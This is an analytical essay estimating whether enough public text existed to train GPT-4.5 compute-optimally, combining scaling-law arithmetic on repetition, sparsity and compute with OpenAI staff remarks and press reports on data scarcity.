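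A developer with text to spare also has to decide how strictly to filter it. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over a raw web collection gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered version of it. They expect something between the two to work best. For the dense 1e26 run, a developer could keep 56 percent of an already filtered collection and use it once. That is far from either extreme, so the developer would not have to make a hard choice between quality and repetition.

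### Public English text alone falls short

The answer changes if the developer uses only English web text from Common Crawl. Full deduplication leaves about 4 trillion tokens. Repeating them four times gives:

4 trillion × 4 = 16 trillion training tokens

Four passes over 4 trillion tokens give 16 trillion training tokens, less than the 18.3 trillion needed. Because repeated tokens are worth less than fresh ones, those four passes are worth only 2.8 to 3.7 times the collection, or 11 to 15 trillion fresh tokens. With the slightly larger count of 4.4 trillion in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, four passes give 17.6 trillion tokens, worth 12 to 16 trillion fresh ones, which is still too little. A fifth pass over the 4 trillion tokens would raise the training tokens to 20 trillion, but even by the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, those would be worth only 18.1 trillion fresh ones.

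This calculation probably makes a shortage look most certain, but it depends on two restrictions that a large developer did not face. The first is the exclusion of code, books and papers. Adding the middle estimate of 2.5 trillion tokens brings the collection to 6.5 trillion, and four passes would then be worth 18 to 24 trillion. That closes the gap, although some of the added text is not in English. Some evidence suggests that all of these sources remain useful for four passes. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven kinds of text, including code and books, the loss on every one kept falling through at least four epochs. Further repetition worsened results most on code, while results on books did not get worse even at sixteen epochs.

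The other restriction is using only Common Crawl. If 45 percent of the 30 trillion web tokens in the middle estimate are in English, a developer with its own large crawl would have 13.5 trillion English tokens and could reach 18.3 trillion with about 1.4 passes over them.

### A very sparse 5e26 run

The hardest case in the table combines the largest budget, the sparsest design and the higher dense ratio. The model has one thirty-second of its parameters active and trains on 240 tokens per active parameter:

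D = √(240 × 5e26/6) = 1.41e14, or 141 trillion tokens

Dividing by 240 gives 590 billion active parameters, and multiplying that by 32 gives about 19 trillion in total.

Four passes over the middle estimate of 32.5 trillion unique tokens would be equivalent to between 91 and 120 trillion fresh tokens, or 64 to 85 percent of the 141 trillion the run needs. Meeting the full requirement in four passes would take 38 to 51 trillion unique tokens. Dividing 141 trillion by four gives only about 35 trillion because it counts repeated tokens as equal to fresh ones. Only the high estimate of 110 trillion tokens is large enough, and with that many the developer would need just 1.3 passes.

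The lower end of the 64 to 85 percent range is more likely, because sparse models are more sensitive to repetition. Jha and colleagues trained a sparse model with 80 million active and 244 million total parameters on 1.6 billion tokens. With four passes over the data, that is about 1.6 unique tokens per total parameter, and their sparse models of this size were already clearly worse than on fresh text. The 5e26 model would have about 1.9 unique tokens per total parameter. Training for longer doesn't seem to help, since the effect of repetition was almost the same when they quadrupled the training tokens per active parameter from 20 to 80.

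However, there are good reasons to doubt that a developer would have chosen this design. At two bytes each, 19 trillion parameters take up about 38 terabytes, the memory of nearly 60 servers with eight H100s each. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) started from this memory constraint in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. For a fixed total size and compute, the best models had about 20 percent of their parameters active. They also warn that the sparsity experiments by Apple researchers, which underlie the multipliers used here, probably gave the larger models too little training.

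If one fifth of the parameters are active, the square-root pattern raises a dense ratio of 20 to about 45 tokens per active parameter. A 5e26 run then needs 61 trillion training tokens, or 22 trillion unique tokens with four passes. If the dense ratio is 40, the run needs 86 trillion training tokens, or 31 trillion unique tokens with four passes. Both four-pass figures are within the middle estimate. So a moderately sparse model of this size would have had enough text, assuming the best share of active parameters is similar in models thousands of times larger than the ones in the study.

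The same study also found that sparse models could still beat dense ones of equal total size when the additional tokens came from reusing data. This comparison is more relevant to a developer short of text than the one with unlimited fresh text, because the alternative to a sparse model trained on slightly too little text is usually a dense model trained on the same text.

### What a shortfall would have cost

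A developer with too little text can still spend its whole compute budget by training a larger model on fewer tokens. The loss equation that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the Chinchilla data gives a way to price this for a dense model:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 1e26 FLOP, loss is lowest for a model with 1.02 trillion parameters trained on 16.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term adds 0.03214 to the loss floor of 1.8172, and the text term adds 0.03056, for a total of 0.06270 above the floor.

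If the developer has only half as many tokens, 8.2 trillion, it can double the model's parameters to keep compute the same. Halving the text multiplies the text term by 2^0.3658, or 1.289, which raises it to 0.03938. Doubling the parameters divides the parameter term by 2^0.3478, or 1.273, which lowers it to 0.02526. The two terms now add up to 0.06464, about 3 percent more than before.

To express this as lost compute, we can ask what smaller budget would give the same loss if the developer had all the text it wanted. When a developer splits each budget optimally, the total above the floor shrinks as compute to the power 0.1783. This exponent is αβ/(α+β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters and text. The equivalent share of the budget is therefore:

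(0.06464/0.06270)^(−1/0.1783) ≈ 0.84

Having half the optimal tokens costs about as much as losing 16 percent of the compute. The table repeats the calculation for other shortfalls.

| Share of optimal tokens | Training tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Equivalent optimal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.4 trillion | 1.02 trillion | 16 | 1.8799 | 1e26 FLOP |
| Three quarters | 12.3 trillion | 1.35 trillion | 9 | 1.8802 | 9.7e25 FLOP |
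| Half | 8.2 trillion | 2.03 trillion | 4 | 1.8818 | 8.4e25 FLOP |
| A quarter | 4.1 trillion | 4.06 trillion | 1 | 1.8878 | 5.1e25 FLOP |

A small shortfall in text wastes almost no compute, because the curve of loss against model size is flat near its minimum. The waste then rises quickly, from 3 percent of the compute with three quarters of the optimal amount of text to about half with a quarter of it.

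Another fit gives nearly the same estimates of wasted compute. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the loss equation to DeepMind's runs on C4 and got an exponent of 0.353 for both parameters and text. With their constants, training on half the optimal number of tokens wastes 15 percent of the compute, and training on a quarter wastes 48 percent. These runs also come from the 2022 study, so the agreement shows only that the choice of text made little difference.

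#### Repeating the text instead

The bottom row of the table nearly matches the English-only case, which has about 4 trillion tokens. A developer with that much text would probably not train a 4-trillion-parameter model on a single pass. It could instead keep the model at 1.02 trillion parameters and repeat the text four times, using the same compute. If the four passes are as useful as 3.7 times as much new text, the share of compute wasted falls from about half to 8 percent. If they are as useful as only 2.8 times as much, it falls to 31 percent.

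Two passes with a 2-trillion-parameter model are a reasonable compromise. They would lose 15 to 22 percent of the compute, based on Chai and Xiong's range for the value of a second-epoch token. This option is worse than four passes if repeated text keeps most of its value, and better if it does not. The best choice depends on how repetition affects very large models, which nobody has tested. Even the worst of these options recovers more than a third of the compute lost in a single pass.

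#### How far to trust the prices

The refitted equation is more reliable for estimating how quickly loss rises away from the best split between parameters and tokens than for finding that split. For small shortfalls, the lost compute depends mainly on the sum of the two exponents, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate each with a standard error of about 0.02. But their uncertainty range for the best ratio at 1e26 FLOP runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The developer with 8.2 trillion tokens would have no shortfall at a ratio of 4, but at 40 the run would need about 26 trillion tokens, and training on only 8.2 trillion would waste 37 percent of the compute instead of 16 percent.

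The estimated penalty for using a quarter of the tokens is also less certain than the penalty for using half, because it assumes the equation still holds at one token per parameter. Some of the runs below 0.4 tokens per parameter, which Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit, had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. If such problems begin at a somewhat higher ratio in very large models, the true penalty would be more than half.

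The equation also measures only average prediction error, so a difference of 0.002 in loss is weak evidence about particular skills. A collection that is short of text overall could be especially short of advanced mathematics, for example, and a larger model can't make up for facts missing from its training data.

#### The larger model's running costs

The training comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterward. A model with 2.03 trillion parameters uses twice as much compute for each token it produces as one with 1.02 trillion, a difference of about 2e12 FLOP.

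Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 133 billion tokens. If one model produced all of that, the doubling would add 2.7e23 FLOP a day. In about two months, the added compute would reach 1.6e25 FLOP, as much as the shortfall wasted in training. GPT-4.5 would have taken longer to reach that total because it would have handled only part of OpenAI's traffic. Still, for a widely used model, the extra compute used to run it would soon exceed the extra compute used to train it.

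A developer could avoid them by keeping the model at 1.02 trillion parameters and stopping after one pass over the 8.2 trillion tokens. This would use 5e25 FLOP, half the budget, and reach the same loss as an optimal run of about 4.8e25 FLOP, so little of that compute would be wasted. The developer would have no good use for the other half of the budget unless it repeated the text.

### Which assumption matters most

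The answer depends most on the amount of unique web text. The next table ranks the main assumptions by how much varying each one across its plausible range changes the text needed or available.

| Assumption | Range | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unique web text | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | 10 times |
| Number of passes | One to four | 2.8 to 3.7 times |
| Sparsity | Dense to 1/32 active | 2.4 times |
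| Compute budget | 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Dense scaling law, at 3e26 FLOP | DeepSeek's exponent to Meta's law | 2.2 times |
| Training beyond the compute-optimal ratio | 20 to 100 tokens per parameter | 2.2 times |
| Value of four passes | 2.8 to 3.7 collections | 1.3 times |
| Code, books and papers, with 30 trillion web tokens | 1 to 10 trillion tokens | 1.3 times |

One-pass requirements in the demand table range from 18 to 141 trillion tokens, a nearly eightfold spread that reflects differences in budget, scaling law and sparsity. The uncertainty about the supply of web text alone is larger, at tenfold. Because required tokens scale with the square root of tokens per parameter, an error in that ratio affects the comparison between supply and demand less than an error of the same proportion in the supply estimate.

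Much of the uncertainty about web text is about how far a developer's own crawl extended beyond Common Crawl and how much of the additional text was new. OpenAI could have measured both by deduplicating its collection and counting what was left, but outsiders can only extrapolate from Common Crawl. The choice of languages matters less than the crawl. The middle estimate for English web text, plus code, books and papers, comes to about 16 trillion tokens. With four passes, that would cover the Chinchilla rule at all three budgets, while the low estimate would not cover all three even with every language included.

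How much to repeat the text is the most important decision under the developer's control. Repetition has a smaller range than the web estimate, but at the middle supply figure it changes more of the verdicts on whether there was enough text, because many of the one-pass requirements lie between 32.5 and 110 trillion tokens.

Developers often deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, and Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the usual ratio reasonable. At 3e26 FLOP, a dense model with 100 tokens per parameter would have 0.7 trillion parameters and train on 71 trillion tokens. Training in one pass would require more than twice the middle supply estimate, but training in four passes would require only about 25 trillion unique tokens.

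### When the middle estimate would run out

Rearranging the compute formula gives the largest budget that a given amount of text can support:

C = 6 × D²/r

Here D is the number of available tokens, counting repeats at their corrected value, and r is the best ratio of tokens to active parameters. With the middle estimate of 32.5 trillion tokens and a ratio of 20, C is 3.2e26 FLOP. This is almost exactly the central estimate of GPT-4.5's compute budget, so a dense compute-optimal run of that size would use about all of the available text in a single pass.

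Compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so four passes over the text raise the compute limit by a factor of 8 to 14. The table shows the result for each design. For Llama 3's law, the calculation uses Meta's exponent of 0.53 instead of a fixed ratio.

| Design | Limit with one pass | Limit with four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20-to-1 rule | 3.2e26 FLOP | 2.5e27–4.3e27 FLOP |
| Llama 3's law | 1.4e26 FLOP | 9.5e26–1.6e27 FLOP |
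| 1/8 active | 1.1e26 FLOP | 8.3e26–1.4e27 FLOP |
| 1/32 active | 5.3e25 FLOP | 4.1e26–7.2e26 FLOP |
| 1/32 active, high case | 2.6e25 FLOP | 2.1e26–3.6e26 FLOP |

Villalobos and colleagues place the limit much later, projecting that developers will use the full stock of public text when training runs reach about 5e28 FLOP, with 2028 as the median year. They assume the same 20 tokens per parameter but an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, compared with 91 to 120 trillion for four passes over the middle estimate. Because the compute limit grows with the square of the stock, three to four times as much text raises it by a factor of 11 to 19. They start from the whole indexed web, keep 10 to 40 percent of it and discount less for duplicates than the middle estimate does, so their date is better read as the high-supply case. They calculate that training on five times as many tokens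 per parameter would lower the limit to 6e27 FLOP and bring it forward by about a year.

A developer who runs out of text in this sense can still benefit from more compute by training a larger model or adding more passes, but only up to a point. Chai and Xiong estimated that point for small models. With 1 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest for a model with 297 million parameters after 5.6 epochs, and within the range they tested, any further compute raised it. Keeping the same proportions for 32.5 trillion tokens gives a model with about 10 trillion parameters and about 1e28 FLOP of training compute, more than 30 times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. This extrapolates their result to a collection more than 30,000 times larger, and the limit would probably be higher with weight decay, which they did not use.

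## Why did developers report a shortage of data?

In 2024 and 2025, people at OpenAI described good training data as scarce. They were mostly talking about particular kinds of text, and about how much models learn from it, rather than the total number of tokens. This conflicts less than it seems to with the estimates above, which suggest that a dense model of GPT-4.5's size could have had enough text with little or no repetition.

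### What OpenAI's team said in April 2025

In April 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded a conversation about GPT-4.5 with three of the people who built it. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a summary of the recording, they were Tootoonchian, the system architect quoted earlier; Alex Paino, who worked on the training data; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency.

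The clearest remark about data is in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* notes, which transcribe parts of the conversation but don't always name the speaker. The speaker says that OpenAI was mostly limited by compute up to and including GPT-4, but that starting with GPT-4.5, "for some aspects of the data", the team was "much more data bound". In another set of notes, Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a speaker says "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce".

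Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* concludes from these remarks that developers are increasingly exhausting the data that exists, but nobody says this in the lines it quotes. The team also didn't mean that OpenAI had chips to spare. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-4.5 launched at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI was still deciding whether to keep offering it to outside developers because it cost so much to run.

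### The reports about Orion

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "Orion" internally, as Altman confirmed in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Press reports about Orion from late 2024 therefore describe GPT-4.5.

In November 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported that the improvement of large language models seemed to be slowing. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it was better at language but not consistently better at programming. OpenAI researchers gave a lack of high-quality training data as one reason. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) adds that OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as the supply of new data dwindled.

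Some people at OpenAI disputed the idea of a slowdown. On 10 November, someone inside the company replied that the traditional scaling laws are "absolutely still a thing", according to Marketing AI Institute.

*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), published in the Wall Street Journal that December, gave a more detailed account. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI's researchers decided they needed more diverse, high-quality data and felt the public internet did not have enough.

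Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, reproduces most of the article, including its history of the training runs, with some changes. OpenAI began a large run in May 2024 and expected it to last until November. During the run, the researchers found that the data was less varied than they had thought, which their smaller test runs had not shown. They had spent too much time and money to start again, so they looked for a wider range of text and added it during training. It is unclear how much this helped. In the April conversation, a speaker recalled that some changes made during the run worked better than expected, but it is unclear from Deciphr AI's notes whether these were changes to the data.

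Seetharaman's article also gives an estimate of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, which may explain why OpenAI first felt short of data with GPT-4.5. That is well below the middle supply estimate of 32.5 trillion, but a model with ten times GPT-4's compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters needs √10 times as much text, or about 41 trillion tokens. For the first time, OpenAI would have had to repeat a substantial amount of text, accept worse text, or train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. But the 13 trillion may include repeated text, in which case GPT-4 was already closer to the limit.

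### Sutskever's "peak data"

The best-known claim of a shortage came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company earlier in 2024. At the NeurIPS research conference that December, he predicted that "pre-training", the initial training on large amounts of text, would end. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said that compute keeps growing but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached peak data.

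The claim of a shortage is about a trend, and estimated growth rates support it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Compute-optimal text grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow about 2.2-fold a year, while the indexed web grows by 10 percent at most. Training on the same text four times would offset only 1.3 to 1.6 years of that growth.

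Sutskever still expected existing data to take AI further, according to a news report reposted by Low (2024), and he did not say that developers had already run out. His remarks are therefore compatible with a training run in 2024 having enough text.

### Too little code and mathematics

A developer can have plenty of text overall and still be short of particular kinds. The middle supply estimate includes only about 1 trillion tokens of public code. If code made up 10 percent of a 32-trillion-token run, the developer would need just over three passes through all of that code. At 30 percent, the share Videau and colleagues used in their experiments, it would need almost ten.

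A test run on 300 billion tokens would need at most 90 billion tokens of code at the same shares, so it would not have to repeat any. This could be one reason why OpenAI did not see the problem in its smaller runs, although the problem was reported as a lack of variety, not specifically of code.

OpenAI's hiring is good evidence of a shortage in particular subjects. The company paid programmers and mathematicians to write new code, solve problems and explain their reasoning. According to the passages on Slashdot, even 1,000 writers each producing 5,000 words a day would need months to reach a billion tokens. At that rate, they would need about 130 years to write 1 percent of a 32-trillion-token collection. Hiring writers is therefore too slow to fix a general shortage, but it can fill small gaps in valuable subjects. The April remark about "some aspects of the data" is also consistent with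 a shortage in particular subjects, as is Paino's reported wish for better ways to use limited data in specific domains.

Some of the new material may have been for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. That stage needs far less text than pretraining but depends more on its quality, so OpenAI might have hired the same people even if web text were unlimited.

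Orion's uneven programming results are only limited evidence of a data shortage. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Anthropic had access to much the same public code. *Scaling Laws*, an industry analysis by Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), attributes much of Claude 3.6 Sonnet's improvement to synthetic data and feedback from a larger Claude model that Anthropic never released. If this is right, better post-training could make up for a shortage of human-written code, so scarce code alone would not explain Orion's results.

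### A model that needed more text

Sparsity could have caused a more general shortage. At 3e26 FLOP, a model with one eighth of its parameters active needs about 55 trillion tokens. That is well above the middle estimate of supply, although four passes over the data would provide enough.

Dylan Patel, a co-author of *Scaling Laws*, says in an interview summarised in Video Highlight's *Dylan Patel* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on too little data for its size. By his account, the model memorised text early in training, which made its first test scores misleadingly high, and then had trouble generalising. A sparse model would be especially vulnerable to this, since Jha and colleagues found that damage from repetition tracks total parameters. But an oversized dense model could behave the same way, so we can infer little from his claim about whether GPT-4.5 is sparse.

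It is also unconfirmed, because the source is a machine-written summary of an outside analyst's remarks, and Patel mentions a second possible cause of trouble, a software bug that lasted for months. OpenAI's own account is evidence against severe memorisation. The team judged the model partly by its loss on the company's internal code, which they kept out of the training data, and Selsam reportedly said that the scaling laws held up well for GPT-4.5. A model that had mostly memorised its training text should have done worse than predicted on code it had never seen.

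However, an accurate forecast doesn't prove that text was plentiful. If OpenAI based its forecast on smaller models with equally few tokens per parameter, the forecast would already include the performance lost from having too little text.

Sparsity may have contributed, but there is little direct evidence that it did. None of the staff quoted here mention it. Sparsity would also raise demand for every kind of text, whereas the team spoke of only some aspects of the data.

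### Text that existed but OpenAI did not have

The supply estimates measure how much text a developer could have collected. OpenAI may have collected less, or its text may have overlapped more than the token count suggested. Seetharaman's account of the 2024 run supports this. The researchers looked for a wider range of text after training had begun, which would have been pointless if they had already collected everything useful.

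OpenAI also filtered its data for quality and removed personal information and material that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Only the quality filter is likely to have removed a large share of the text.

Other companies had private text that OpenAI could not use. Patel and colleagues argue that the shortage matters less to the main AI companies and claim that Meta alone has about 100 times as much data as the public internet, if it can lawfully use that data. This figure presumably includes photographs and video, because the earlier estimates of Facebook's text, 100 to 140 trillion tokens, are smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate for the indexed web.

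For a dense 3e26 FLOP run, OpenAI would have run short of data after four passes over its text only if it had fewer than about 11 trillion unique tokens. If the estimate of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 is right and most of them were unique, OpenAI already had more than that in 2023. So a smaller collection could explain why the team had to repeat text or search for more, but probably not a complete lack of usable tokens.

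The data OpenAI generated with other models is only weak evidence of a shortage. OpenAI's system card mentions "data derived from smaller models" when describing techniques for making GPT-4.5 easier to steer and more natural in conversation. Griffin's copy of the newspaper article describes plans to train Orion on text from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but gives no amounts.

### Smaller gains from the same text

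A team can also be "data bound" when it has plenty of tokens but its models learn too little from them. Several remarks in the April conversation fit this sense. A speaker in Deciphr AI's notes praises the GPT design for using data productively, but sees "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain". Selsam reportedly said current models learn language 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficiently than humans. In Lockwood's transcript, a speaker expects progress from "stacking data efficiency wins" of 10 or 20 percent each, and considers it foolish to predict without a reason that progress will stall.

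The Decoder interprets Sutskever's comparison with fossil fuels in a similar way. Anyone can copy a file, but the copies contain no new knowledge for a model to learn.

The loss equation refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much less extra compute helps when the amount of text is fixed. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss, starting from a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 3e26 FLOP.

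| Increase in compute | Text and parameters both grow | Only parameters grow |
|---|---|---|
| 3e26 to 3e27 FLOP | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 3e27 to 3e28 FLOP | 0.011 | 0.007 |

Without more text, the first tenfold increase in compute brings almost 90 percent of the normal gain, and the second brings about 60 percent. The second figure is less reliable because the final model would have only 0.2 tokens per parameter, fewer than in any run used in the fit.

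Keeping the amount of text fixed therefore has a fairly small effect on the average loss at first, but it makes the model much larger. After the first increase in compute, the developer would have a model with 16 trillion parameters instead of about 5 trillion and pay roughly three times as much to produce each word. A company already struggling with GPT-4.5's running costs would have good reason to want models that learn more from each token.

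A comment quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* notes that returns to compute have always diminished, but that the rumours in late 2024 hinted at something worse than the scaling laws predicted. Later evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Selsam's remark suggests that GPT-4.5's loss followed the expected curve. An analysis summarised in TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) found that its benchmark results were also roughly what past models would predict, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others.

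Smaller gains from the same text and shortages in particular subjects together fit the testimony best. They explain why the team was interested in data efficiency and why it qualified its wording. Both could happen without the total supply of tokens running out.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI believes its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this other than a shortage of text.

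One explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train models to reason through problems, and tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with these techniques could reach the same performance as before with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustrative example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training works as well as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

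The other reason was time. OpenAI faced strong competition, particularly from Anthropic in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for. It would also have required more post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. More web pages would not have fixed this data shortage.

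These reasons remain persuasive even if fresh text was scarce. In the table above, ten times as much compute loses only about an eighth of its benefit when the amount of text stays fixed. A technique that gave the same performance for a tenth of the pre-training compute would have been attractive with or without more text.

Chips were also a limit. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to follow the pattern of earlier GPT models. You's estimate in Transformer is that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in early 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, insisted that "pre-training isn't dead" and attributed the pause to cheaper gains from reasoning. Transformer's article is not independent support for Epoch AI's account, since it uses that account as a key source and the article's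 author helped edit the account.

Patel also described compute as the obstacle. According to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel breaks down OpenAI's compute ceiling, China's robotics dominance* (2025), he said in June 2025 that OpenAI could not start its next large run until its Stargate data centre in Texas opened. This is consistent with the April remark about no longer being compute constrained, because OpenAI could have had enough chips for the best model it then knew how to train but too few for another tenfold increase in compute.

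Compute was probably a tighter limit than text on a dense model in 2025, according to all the text estimates. With four passes over the middle collection, a dense run of 1e27 FLOP would have had ample text under the Chinchilla rule, while a model with one eighth of its parameters active would have been close to the limit of the available text. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that shortages of high-quality text, or of the practice tasks used in post-training, could make further growth harder than it anticipated.
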